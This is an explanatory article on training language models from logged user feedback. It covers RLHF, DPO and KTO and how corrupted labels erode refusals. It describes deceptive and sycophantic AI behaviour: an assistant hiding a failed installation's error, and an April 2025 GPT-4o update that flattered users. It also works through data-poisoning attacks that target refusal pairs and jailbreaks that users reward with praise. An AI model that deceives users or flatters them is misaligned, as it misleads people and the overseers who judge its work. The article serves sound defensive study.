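# Filtering unsafe data and resisting corrupted feedback when language models learn from logged interactions

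## How a language model learns from logged human feedback

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), then train it further until it answers questions and follows instructions. Much of that further training uses people's judgements of the model's own answers. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its usual three-stage recipe to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI built in 2022. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and finally train the first model to give answers that the second scores higher.

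Hired annotators supply many of these judgements, at considerable cost. People also supply them when they use chatbots, writing assistants and coding tools, and developers can keep the records for later training. Some of those records contain harmful text, and some of the reactions in them are mistaken, biased or planted, so a model that learns the data well can become less safe. Developers can filter the records, choose a training loss that tolerates wrong labels, or limit how much training on the data can change the model. Each of these defences alters part of the training procedure, so this section explains that procedure first.

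### What a log contains

Logged feedback consists of stored records of a prompt, a model's response and a person's reaction to it, which at its simplest is a vote. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) represents a record with a vote as $(x, y, f)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, and $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down. The prompt usually includes the conversation so far. According to Anthropic's consumer help page *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks either thumb, the company stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. A page of the same title for business customers states that Anthropic does not train on their data by default, but may do so if they send feedback through the same buttons. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it used thumbs data from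 ChatGPT as one of several reward signals in an April 2025 update.

A person can also compare two responses to the same prompt. This produces a preference pair, which consists of the two responses and a label for which one the person preferred. Votes and comparisons are explicit feedback because the person meant to judge the responses.

Implicit feedback takes more interpretation. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a yes or no on whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains that they asked for only yes or no. The record consists of the conversation, the response and the user's next message. Most next messages are less informative. In *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026), a language model classified 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a large collection of real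 chatbot conversations. About 82% expressed no verdict on the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

Logs can also include users' edits to a response. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) records the context, the response and the user's edited version, and calls it an "empty edit" when the user leaves the response unchanged. A developer can train the model to imitate the edited version, treat it as the preferred response in a pair with the original, or count the changes and use the total as a penalty. The choice matters because a user may stop editing once the text is good enough, so the edited version can be a poor example to imitate but still better than the original.

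### From comparisons to a reward model

To learn from comparisons, a developer needs some account of how a label arises. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, the reward, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

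$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, and 3 gives 95%. The model therefore allows for some disagreement between people, so a label that goes against the majority is not necessarily an error.

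A reward model is a language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its adjustable parameters. Training picks the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, here over the preference pairs in the log $D$, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out in a survey for statisticians, comparisons can reveal only differences in reward. Adding 10 to the score of every response leaves the loss unchanged. A high score therefore means "better than the alternatives people saw", which is compatible with all of them being bad. The same survey notes that the basic model assumes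 one scale of quality for everyone, although annotators differ in expertise, attention and values.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In the last stage of RLHF the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Left to run freely, this process finds responses that score well because the reward model is wrong about them. Developers therefore penalise departure from a reference model, normally the language model as it stood before this stage. The full objective is to maximise

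$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The symbol $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over responses from the model being trained. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they differ more. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the main reason for the penalty is that the reward model is accurate only on responses like those it learned from.

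The usual algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which also caps the size of each step. The objective itself has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The best model under the penalty is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward. The reweighting can be severe. At $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, a reward lead of 0.5 multiplies the odds of one response against another by $e^5$, or about 148.

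### The DPO loss

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses that solution to do without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues solved the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from another. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model and its reference. Write $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the log-ratio $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss is then

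$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[\,r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\,\big]\Big)$$

Suppose a user asks how to get into an ex-partner's email account. One response declines, the other gives working instructions, and an annotator prefers the refusal. For simplicity, these are the only two possible responses. The reference model declines with probability 0.90, and after some training the current model declines with probability 0.95. The log-ratios are $\log(0.95/0.90) = 0.054$ for the refusal and $\log(0.05/0.10) = -0.693$ for the instructions, a difference of 0.747. Multiplying this difference by $\beta = 0.1$ gives 0.0747, which is the margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$. So $\sigma$ is 0.519 and the loss is $-\log 0.519 = 0.656$. Before training, both log-ratios were zero and the loss was $\log 2 = 0.693$, so training has reduced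 the loss slightly.

Each training step pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down. The push is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, so it is large when the model's current ranking contradicts the label and small when they agree.

### The KTO loss for single ratings

DPO needs pairs, and a thumbs-up comes alone. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for this case, Kahneman-Tversky optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point. In the notation for votes, and with equal weight on both kinds of vote, it is

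$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,f)\sim D}\Big[1 - \sigma\big(f\,\beta\,[\,r_\theta(x,y) - z_0\,]\big)\Big], \qquad r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the current and reference models. The loss falls as the log-ratio of a thumbs-up response rises above $z_0$, or as that of a thumbs-down response drops below it. Sampling enough responses to compute $z_0$ exactly would be slow, so Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. The full version weights good and bad ratings separately, which helps when one kind is scarce. In their tests on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, even though it used only a good or bad label for each response.

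### Fixed logs and fresh data

Offline training uses a fixed log. DPO and KTO normally run this way, with the developer collecting all the records before training starts. In on-policy training, the current model generates the responses ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model being trained). RLHF with PPO combines features of both, because the current model generates the responses but a reward model fitted to old labels scores them.

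The model that wrote the logged answers can be very different from the one being trained. Kleine Buening and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3 and Olmo3 models on WildChat conversations in which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers. They describe their offline loss as a biased stand-in for the on-policy one, but training with it still improved most of their benchmark scores.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, works to avoid the gap. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training an autocomplete model on which suggestions users accept. The update formula is correct only for suggestions drawn from the model being updated, so after each step Cursor releases the new model to users and collects new data, a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a cycle of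 about five hours for the company's coding agent.

An offline learner cannot test whether a label was right, because it cannot show the response to a second person or try another response on the same user. The label totals also cannot separate real disagreement from accidental reversals. Suppose 80% of the labels on some kind of pair favour response A. Opinion may divide 80 to 20, with every label faithful. Or 90% of people may prefer A while accidents reverse one label in eight, since $0.9 \times 0.875 + 0.1 \times 0.125 = 0.80$. The log is the same in both cases. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) study such reversals in *Provably Robust DPO*, and assume in their theory that the learner already knows how often they happen.

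Collecting new feedback helps correct accidental labeling errors. If a wrong label has made the model give a bad response more often, users will see that response again and some will rate it poorly. But if users share a mistaken preference, their new feedback will repeat it.

### What a wrong label does to a safe model

From here on, a safe model is one that refuses to help with serious harm, is honest even when the user would rather hear something else, and does not manipulate people. It also has no hidden triggers, meaning phrases or circumstances that switch on harmful behaviour ordinary testing would miss. None of the losses above has a term for these properties, so in training they depend only on which responses people marked up or down and on how the reference model already behaves.

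If the label in the email example is reversed, the log records the instructions as the preferred response. The reference model gives the instructions 10% of the time. Training it on this pair alone until the DPO loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474 corresponds to a margin of 0.5, or a 148-fold change in the odds. With the correct label, this training lowers the probability of the instructions from 10% to 0.07%, but with the wrong label it raises the probability to 94%. The loss curve is identical in the two runs, so a developer could not detect the wrong label by watching it. Real models have countless possible responses and train on many other records, and DPO fixes only the relative probability of the two responses, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect more than its size.

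DPO makes reversed labels more harmful because it gives more weight to records that the model currently gets "wrong". Suppose correct records have already taught the model to favour refusal here by a margin of 3. Another correct label then pushes with a weight of 0.047, while a reversed one pushes with a weight of 0.953, twenty times as hard. KTO's push is strongest for ratings near the reference point and fades at both extremes, from 0.25 at the centre to 0.045 at a distance of 3 on the same scale. Ethayarajh and colleagues think this gives some protection against mislabelled records, but KTO may also ignore correct records that are merely hard to learn.

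Reversed labels of this kind occur in real logs. Peng and colleagues found WildChat users reacting angrily to correct refusals, which an automatic pipeline then records as evidence of a bad response. They corrected 572 such cases in a dataset of about 186,000, or 0.3%. On test prompts where refusal was the right answer, their 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the refusal 90.4% of the time with the corrections and 28.5% without them. On harmless prompts, where the helpful answer was right, accuracy was 72.0% with the corrections and 97.0% without them, so the uncorrected model favored compliance in general. The refusal score is sensitive to other changes, since it also fell to 68.3% when they left out an unrelated step that added positive examples. Even so, a language model trained against the uncorrected reward model would receive a higher reward for answering than for refusing on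 most of those dangerous prompts.

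## What it means for feedback to be corrupted

As the WildChat refusals showed, a record can make a model less safe even when every word of the response is harmless. Conversely, a harmful response helps training if its label correctly marks it as bad.

### Harmful text and wrong labels

An unsafe example is a logged record whose text is harmful. A corrupted label is feedback that differs from what an informed, honest judge applying the intended standard would give. The table shows the possible combinations of these two properties, using the request for help getting into an ex-partner's email account.

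| | Right label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful response (working instructions) | The rater marks it bad, and training makes such answers rarer. | The rater marks it good, and training makes such answers more common. |
| Harmless response (a correct refusal) | The rater marks it good, and training makes such refusals more common. | The rater marks it bad, and training makes such refusals rarer. |

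*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces SafetyMix, a benchmark that covers all four combinations. Its simulated users label messages as safe or unsafe. Some label everything correctly, while others label unsafe messages as safe or safe ones as unsafe.

A filter that deletes all harmful text also deletes harmful instructions that raters correctly marked as bad, along with the evidence that people rejected them. That evidence helps only if training uses the label. A developer who trains the model to imitate every logged response teaches it the instructions even where raters marked them as bad. Preference pairs don't fit the table quite as neatly, because a pair about a dangerous request usually contains one harmful response and one refusal. Such a pair is an unsafe example whichever response the rater preferred.

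Honest judges sometimes disagree, so models of corruption describe how the recorded labels as a whole differ from honest ones. Suppose a log contains 1,000 preference pairs. In 150 of them, the user asked for something dangerous, one response refuses and the other complies, and the intended standard always favours the refusal. The other 850 concern ordinary requests. If 100 of the 1,000 labels are wrong, the damage depends on which pairs they belong to.

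### Random flips

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that chance reverses each label with the same probability $\varepsilon$, which is below one half, whatever the pair is about. If an honest rater prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $p$, the log shows that preference with probability

$$\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac12\big)$$

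In the second form, the flips shrink every preference's distance from an even split by the same factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a 95% preference becomes 86% and a 60% preference becomes 58%. The favourite does not change, but the apparent reward gap shrinks, from 2.94 to 1.82 for the 95% preference.

In the example, flips at this rate make about 15 of the 150 refusal labels wrong, and chance would rarely move that number below 8 or above 22. The other 135 or so labels still favor refusal.

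Experiments with random errors are consistent with this. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed labels at random in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference pairs, and trained reward models on the result. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the rewards for preferred and rejected responses shrank more. Reversing 16% of the labels halved it in a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved it in one with 2 billion. In a similar test in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with half its labels randomly corrupted still ranked the right response first on 87.8% of the safety questions in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

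People's mistakes depend on the content, however. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. Wu tested how much the location of errors matters by reversing 30% of the labels, either on the clearest pairs or on the closest ones. The smaller reward model changed its ranking on 23% of comparisons when the clearest pairs were reversed and on 40% when the closest were. The higher figure is nearly the same as when Wu made half of all labels wrong at random.

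### Adversarial corruption

An attacker who can read the log will not spread wrong labels evenly. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, let an attacker inspect all $N$ records and rewrite a bounded share of them. If $z_i$ is the $i$-th record as the learner receives it and $\tilde z_i$ is the original, the only limit is

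$$\#\{\,i : z_i \neq \tilde z_i\,\} \le \varepsilon N$$

The attacker may change the responses as well as the label, though in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) the attacker can change only the label.

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the attacker can put all 100 wrong labels on refusal pairs. Compliance then wins by 100 labels to 50, although the overall error rate is 10%, the same as with random flips. Even 76 wrong labels, or 7.6% of the log, would change the majority. An auditor who rechecks 100 random pairs will find about ten errors in either log, and can tell the logs apart only by sorting the errors by topic. Her sample should include about 15 refusal pairs. One or two of these will be wrong if the errors are random, and about ten if an attacker placed them.

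Mandal and colleagues call their assumption "Huber contamination", as others do in research on robust RLHF. In statistics the name usually means something weaker. The statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964 that each record comes independently from the mixture

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,P + \varepsilon\,Q$$

where $P$ is the honest source and $Q$ is a source of the attacker's choosing. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, set the definitions side by side. Huber's attacker must choose $Q$ before seeing any data, and can only add bad records to the mix, without picking out good ones to remove. The number of bad records is also random, with an average of $\varepsilon N$, whereas Mandal and colleagues put a hard cap on it. Statisticians call the version with a cap and an attacker who reads the data "strong contamination".

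The distinction changes the outcome in the example. If Huber's attacker makes $Q$ consist entirely of mislabeled refusal pairs, about 900 of the 1,000 records are still honest, and 15% of those, or 135, are correctly labeled refusal pairs. The majority therefore still favors refusal, 135 to 100. This attacker would need to control more than 13% of the log to change the majority.

| Source of the 100 wrong labels | Labels for refusal | Labels for compliance | Fitted reward gap | Refusal rate after training |
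|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 135 | 15 | 2.20 | nearly 100% |
| Huber's attacker | 135 | 100 | 0.30 | 99.5% |
| Attacker who reads and rewrites the log | 50 | 100 | −0.69 | 0.9% |

The last two columns treat all the refusal pairs as repeats of a single comparison. The fitted gap is the logarithm of the ratio of the labels. The refusal rate comes from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that refuses 90% of the time. Real training is less exact, but at this setting, even if the labels favour one response only modestly, the trained model almost always gives that response.

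An ordinary user who rates only his own conversations is closer to Huber's attacker, since he adds records without seeing anyone else's. A contractor with access to the whole dataset is closer to the strong attacker. Whether seeing the data helps an attacker depends on the task. Canonne and colleagues report that letting the attacker see the data doesn't change the number of samples needed to estimate an average, but raises the number needed to test whether the average is zero. They suggest that keeping training data secret could be a partial defence against poisoning.

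### Offsets on a few pairs

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, leave the label random but tilt the odds on particular pairs. They add an offset $\delta_i$ to the reward difference of pair $i$:

$$P(y_{1} \succ y_{2} \mid x_i) = \sigma\big(r^*(x_i,y_{1}) - r^*(x_i,y_{2}) + \delta_i\big)$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward. The offset is zero for most pairs and can take any bounded value on the rest. If a refusal's true reward is 3 higher than the alternative's, honest raters choose it 95% of the time. An offset of −3 reduces this to 50%, and an offset of −6 reduces it to 5%. An offset can therefore represent anything from mild prejudice to sabotage. The same offset changes the choice probability more when the two responses have similar true rewards than when one is clearly better.

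Bukharin and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true reward if corruption is sparse, meaning that the number of corrupted pairs grows more slowly than the total number of logged pairs. A constant 10% error rate in the labels does not meet this condition, because doubling the number of pairs also doubles the number of errors.

### Users with their own error rates

Wrong labels often come from the same people. Ju and colleagues give each group of users a transition matrix, which lists how likely its members are to give each label when the true answer is known. For votes on single responses, it is

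$$T_g = \begin{pmatrix} P(\text{marks good}\mid\text{good}) & P(\text{marks good}\mid\text{bad}) \\ P(\text{marks bad}\mid\text{good}) & P(\text{marks bad}\mid\text{bad}) \end{pmatrix}$$

A reliable user has the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ and one who reverses every label has $\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$. If group $g$ makes up a share $G_g$ of the users and everyone votes equally often, the log as a whole has the matrix $\sum_g G_g T_g$. Suppose 90% of users are reliable and 10% approve everything. The combined matrix is

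$$0.9\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + 0.1\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0.1\\0&0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

so one bad response in ten gets approval while no good response gets a bad mark. Random flips at a single rate cannot produce such a one-sided pattern.

Combining the groups also discards the information about who gave which label. If the 100 wrong labels in the example came from 100 different users, each would look like a slip. Ten users who each gave ten wrong labels would stand out, and some filters use this pattern.

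### Systematic bias

The hardest errors to describe come from honest people who share a leaning. Let $b(x,y)$ measure some feature of a response, such as how far it agrees with the user, and let $\mu$ be the weight that raters wrongly give it. Then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\Big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2) + \mu\,\big[b(x,y_1) - b(x,y_2)\big]\Big)$$

In a synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features, and the biased judge's weights are off by $\mu$ in one fixed direction.

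In the example, a shared tilt towards compliance worth 3.7 points of reward would turn a 95% preference for refusal into 33%, which gives about the same 50-to-100 split as the attack, but with no attacker and no user worse than the rest. The tilt affects every pair on which the two responses differ in $b$, so the offsets are not sparse. It also depends on the text, which a transition matrix leaves out. The adversarial definition can cover any 100 wrong labels, but it assumes an attacker with a limited budget, whereas the tilt will produce the same pattern in the next 1,000 pairs.

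A biased log also looks like an unbiased one. If we define a new reward $r' = r^* + \mu b$, the formula becomes an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with no corruption in it. The data fit equally well whether people are biased or want what $r'$ rewards, so no statistical test on the comparisons alone can tell which is true. A developer needs outside information, such as labels from judges who do not share the bias.

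Adding more raters does not correct a bias they share. If five people each err independently one time in five, their majority is wrong 6% of the time. But if a shared bias makes each of them choose the wrong response 60% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stressful working conditions could produce such a bias among paid annotators. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but has no data yet.

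There is better evidence for a leaning towards agreement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief. They compare responses that endorse it, $y_1$, with responses that correct it, $y_0$, and define the bias on a prompt as the average log-odds of preferring agreement:

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0\mid x)}\right]$$

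If $B(x)$ is positive and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the learned reward is on average higher for agreeing. The sign of $B(x)$ depends on the margin in each pair as well as the number of pairs that agreement wins. If agreement wins 60% of the votes in nine pairs out of ten but only 2% in the tenth, $B(x)$ is slightly negative, because the strong preference against agreement in one pair outweighs the weak preference for it in the other nine. When Shapira and colleagues scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses per prompt with public reward models, agreement had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. They generated those responses by asking for agreement or correction, so the figure describes the reward models and not how often users see such answers.

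### By whose standard a label is wrong

Refusal is right by stipulation in all 150 pairs in the example, but real pairs are often less clear. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had judged each pair. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. More than 75% of these disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt. About one in twenty were about whether to comply or refuse, as when someone asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government.

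*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) separates annotation errors, which have an invalid cause such as carelessness, misread instructions or a faulty interface, from legitimate variation between people. Two thoughtful annotators can disagree about the video game without either making such an error. If the developer's rules leave the question open, an informed and honest judge could choose either response, and neither label is corrupted. But if the model should help with this kind of fiction under the rules, a preference for the refusal is wrong by that standard, however carefully the annotator thought about it.

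Leaving such pairs in the data still causes a problem. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models, even when trained on every annotator's label, scored the two responses in a divisive pair about as far apart as those in a pair on which annotators agreed. The trained model then learns one side's answer with confidence.

Asking an annotator to confirm a label does not reliably show whether it matches their original choice. Wu had 50 people choose between responses and explain their choices, and on some trials secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if they had picked it. The participants did not notice 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the accuracy of the swapped response, which described Lucifer as a planet.

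Missing information creates a different problem. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that tries to install software, fails, and hides the error message. The user compares this with an attempt in which the error is visible, and prefers the one that looks clean. Leaving out a constant that scales the gap, they model the choice as

$$P(o \succ o') = \sigma\big(\bar G(o) - \bar G(o')\big)$$

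where $o$ and $o'$ are what the user sees of each attempt, and $\bar G$ is the average value of the outcomes he thinks possible given what he sees. Let success be worth 1 and failure −1, and suppose that a clean screen makes him 80% sure of success. The clean attempt then seems worth 0.6 and the other −1, so he prefers the hidden failure 83% of the time. Both installations failed, and an informed judge who cared only about the result would be indifferent.

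His thanks are sincere and he wants the right thing, but the label is corrupted even by his own standard, because he would withdraw it if he knew what had happened. This is why the definition requires an informed judge. The case also shows that a user can know what he wanted without knowing whether he got it. This limits the argument for learning from users in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), which is that they are the most faithful judges because the intent is theirs.

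A user who prefers flattery may know that his poem is weak and still give a thumbs-up to lavish praise. His label is right by his own standard but wrong by the standard of honesty set for a safe model. If he believes the poem is good, he is more like the user with the failed installation, and better information might change his vote. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias towards agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since raters tend to favour their own beliefs. They have not tested this, but in chatbot logs the same person usually does both.

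The error rate of a log therefore depends on the standard a developer applies to it. If the 100 wrong labels in the example are all honest votes from people who wanted the dangerous answer, the error rate is 10% by the developer's standard and zero by theirs. When a request endangers someone else, there is good reason to prefer the developer's standard, because the person at risk has no vote. The reason is weaker for matters of taste or politics. Xu and colleagues argue that preserving disagreement on these matters is valuable in itself, and a developer who counts every unwelcome label as corruption would be training the model on their own opinions.

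## What users' feedback rewards in practice

Users who mean no harm can still make a model less safe through what they praise and complain about. But only 18% of follow-up messages in the WildChat sample described earlier contained a verdict on the previous answer. Peng and colleagues read 200 of those exchanges themselves and found that, of the messages without a verdict, about 86% were unrelated new requests and 14% were further questions on the same subject.

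Other researchers count much more feedback in the same log. For *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a Meta study, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort WildChat messages. Their figures imply that, excluding opening requests, users retried the request with some correction or added detail in 36% of messages and expressed satisfaction in about 2%. For *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) read 34 WildChat conversations in full and marked feedback in 30 of the 34 second messages. Much of the gap probably comes from their definition, which counts rephrasing a request, or asking for missing information, as negative feedback. A developer who adopts the broad definition gets far more training data, but some of it shows only that the user worded the first request badly.

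### From replies to labels in WildReward

Peng and colleagues had the language model gpt-oss-120b sort users' replies into five levels to turn them into training data: explicit rejection, error correction, neutral, positive engagement and explicit satisfaction. The model defaulted to neutral unless the evidence was strong. Positive engagement includes relevant follow-up questions, on the assumption that a user who wants to know more liked the answer. This assumption is reasonable for someone learning physics, but less so for someone who keeps returning to a chatbot for reassurance.

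They then searched the neutral messages for hidden approval. They counted a neutral message as approval if it came within two turns of the user clearly approving of an answer and was on much the same subject. This added 12,310 positive examples, an increase of 29%. The assumption held in 90% of the 20 cases they checked.

The same language model also rechecked the rejections and error corrections for cases in which the chatbot had rightly refused, and corrected the labels that counted these refusals as failures. It made 572 such corrections. Without them, as described earlier, the reward model usually preferred the dangerous answer. Because the check covers only negative reactions, a record in which a user thanks the chatbot for dangerous instructions still enters the data as a success.

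Peng and colleagues discarded the remaining neutral messages and numbered the other four levels from 1 to 4. They trained a reward model to estimate the chance that a response's level $\ell$ exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The score is the expected level:

$$R(x,y) = 1 + \sum_{k=1}^{3} P(\ell > k \mid x,y)$$

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Unlike a Bradley-Terry reward, this score can be read on its own as an estimate of how satisfied a user would be.

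The resulting reward models did well on correctness. The hard part of RM-Bench tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a better-looking wrong one. The larger model, with 8 billion parameters, chose the right response 69.7% of the time, compared with 62.8% for the best of eight conventional reward models. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about answers that are long and wrong. On RewardBench, however, their model scored 86.0%, while the best conventional one scored 95.1%.

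They also used the reward model to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. The model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6 when it generated fresh answers throughout training, but only to 58.6 when the answers were sampled in advance. Ordinary users' reactions therefore contain information about quality, although none of the six benchmarks tests safety.

### Praise for harmful answers

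Users' praise can reward a good solution, but it can also reward a successful jailbreak, in which a user talks a model out of its safety rules. Liu and colleagues studied the requests that came just before praise in WildChat and in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a website where people try out and compare models. In both logs, these requests were slightly more toxic than requests chosen at random. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a model for answering inappropriate requests instead of refusing. Many of the praised answers in the LMSYS log came from jailbreaks in which users gave praise to encourage the model to go further. In WildChat, however, praise tended to follow clear and demanding requests.

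Refusals made up less than 3% of responses in both logs and were no more common before complaints than elsewhere. Most complaints are about poor answers. The 572 corrections in WildReward could still have a large effect because they were all about refusals.

Extracting feedback from conversations also introduces errors. In conversations that people had fully annotated, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Peng and colleagues report high accuracy for gpt-oss-120b, but they checked a smaller set of categories.

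Liu and colleagues then tested whether training on the feedback improved two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral. In one version, they used KTO to encourage answers that had drawn praise and discourage ones that had drawn complaints. In the others, they had GPT-4o-mini write new answers and trained the models to imitate them. The table gives the results for Vicuna with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-turn questions, while WildBench uses longer, more detailed requests from real users.

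| Training | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaint helped on the short questions and hurt on the detailed ones, and the pattern was similar for Mistral. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess at unstated wishes may follow clearly stated ones less closely. Learning from praise and complaints alone did little for Vicuna, though it helped Mistral, which started from much lower scores.

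### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

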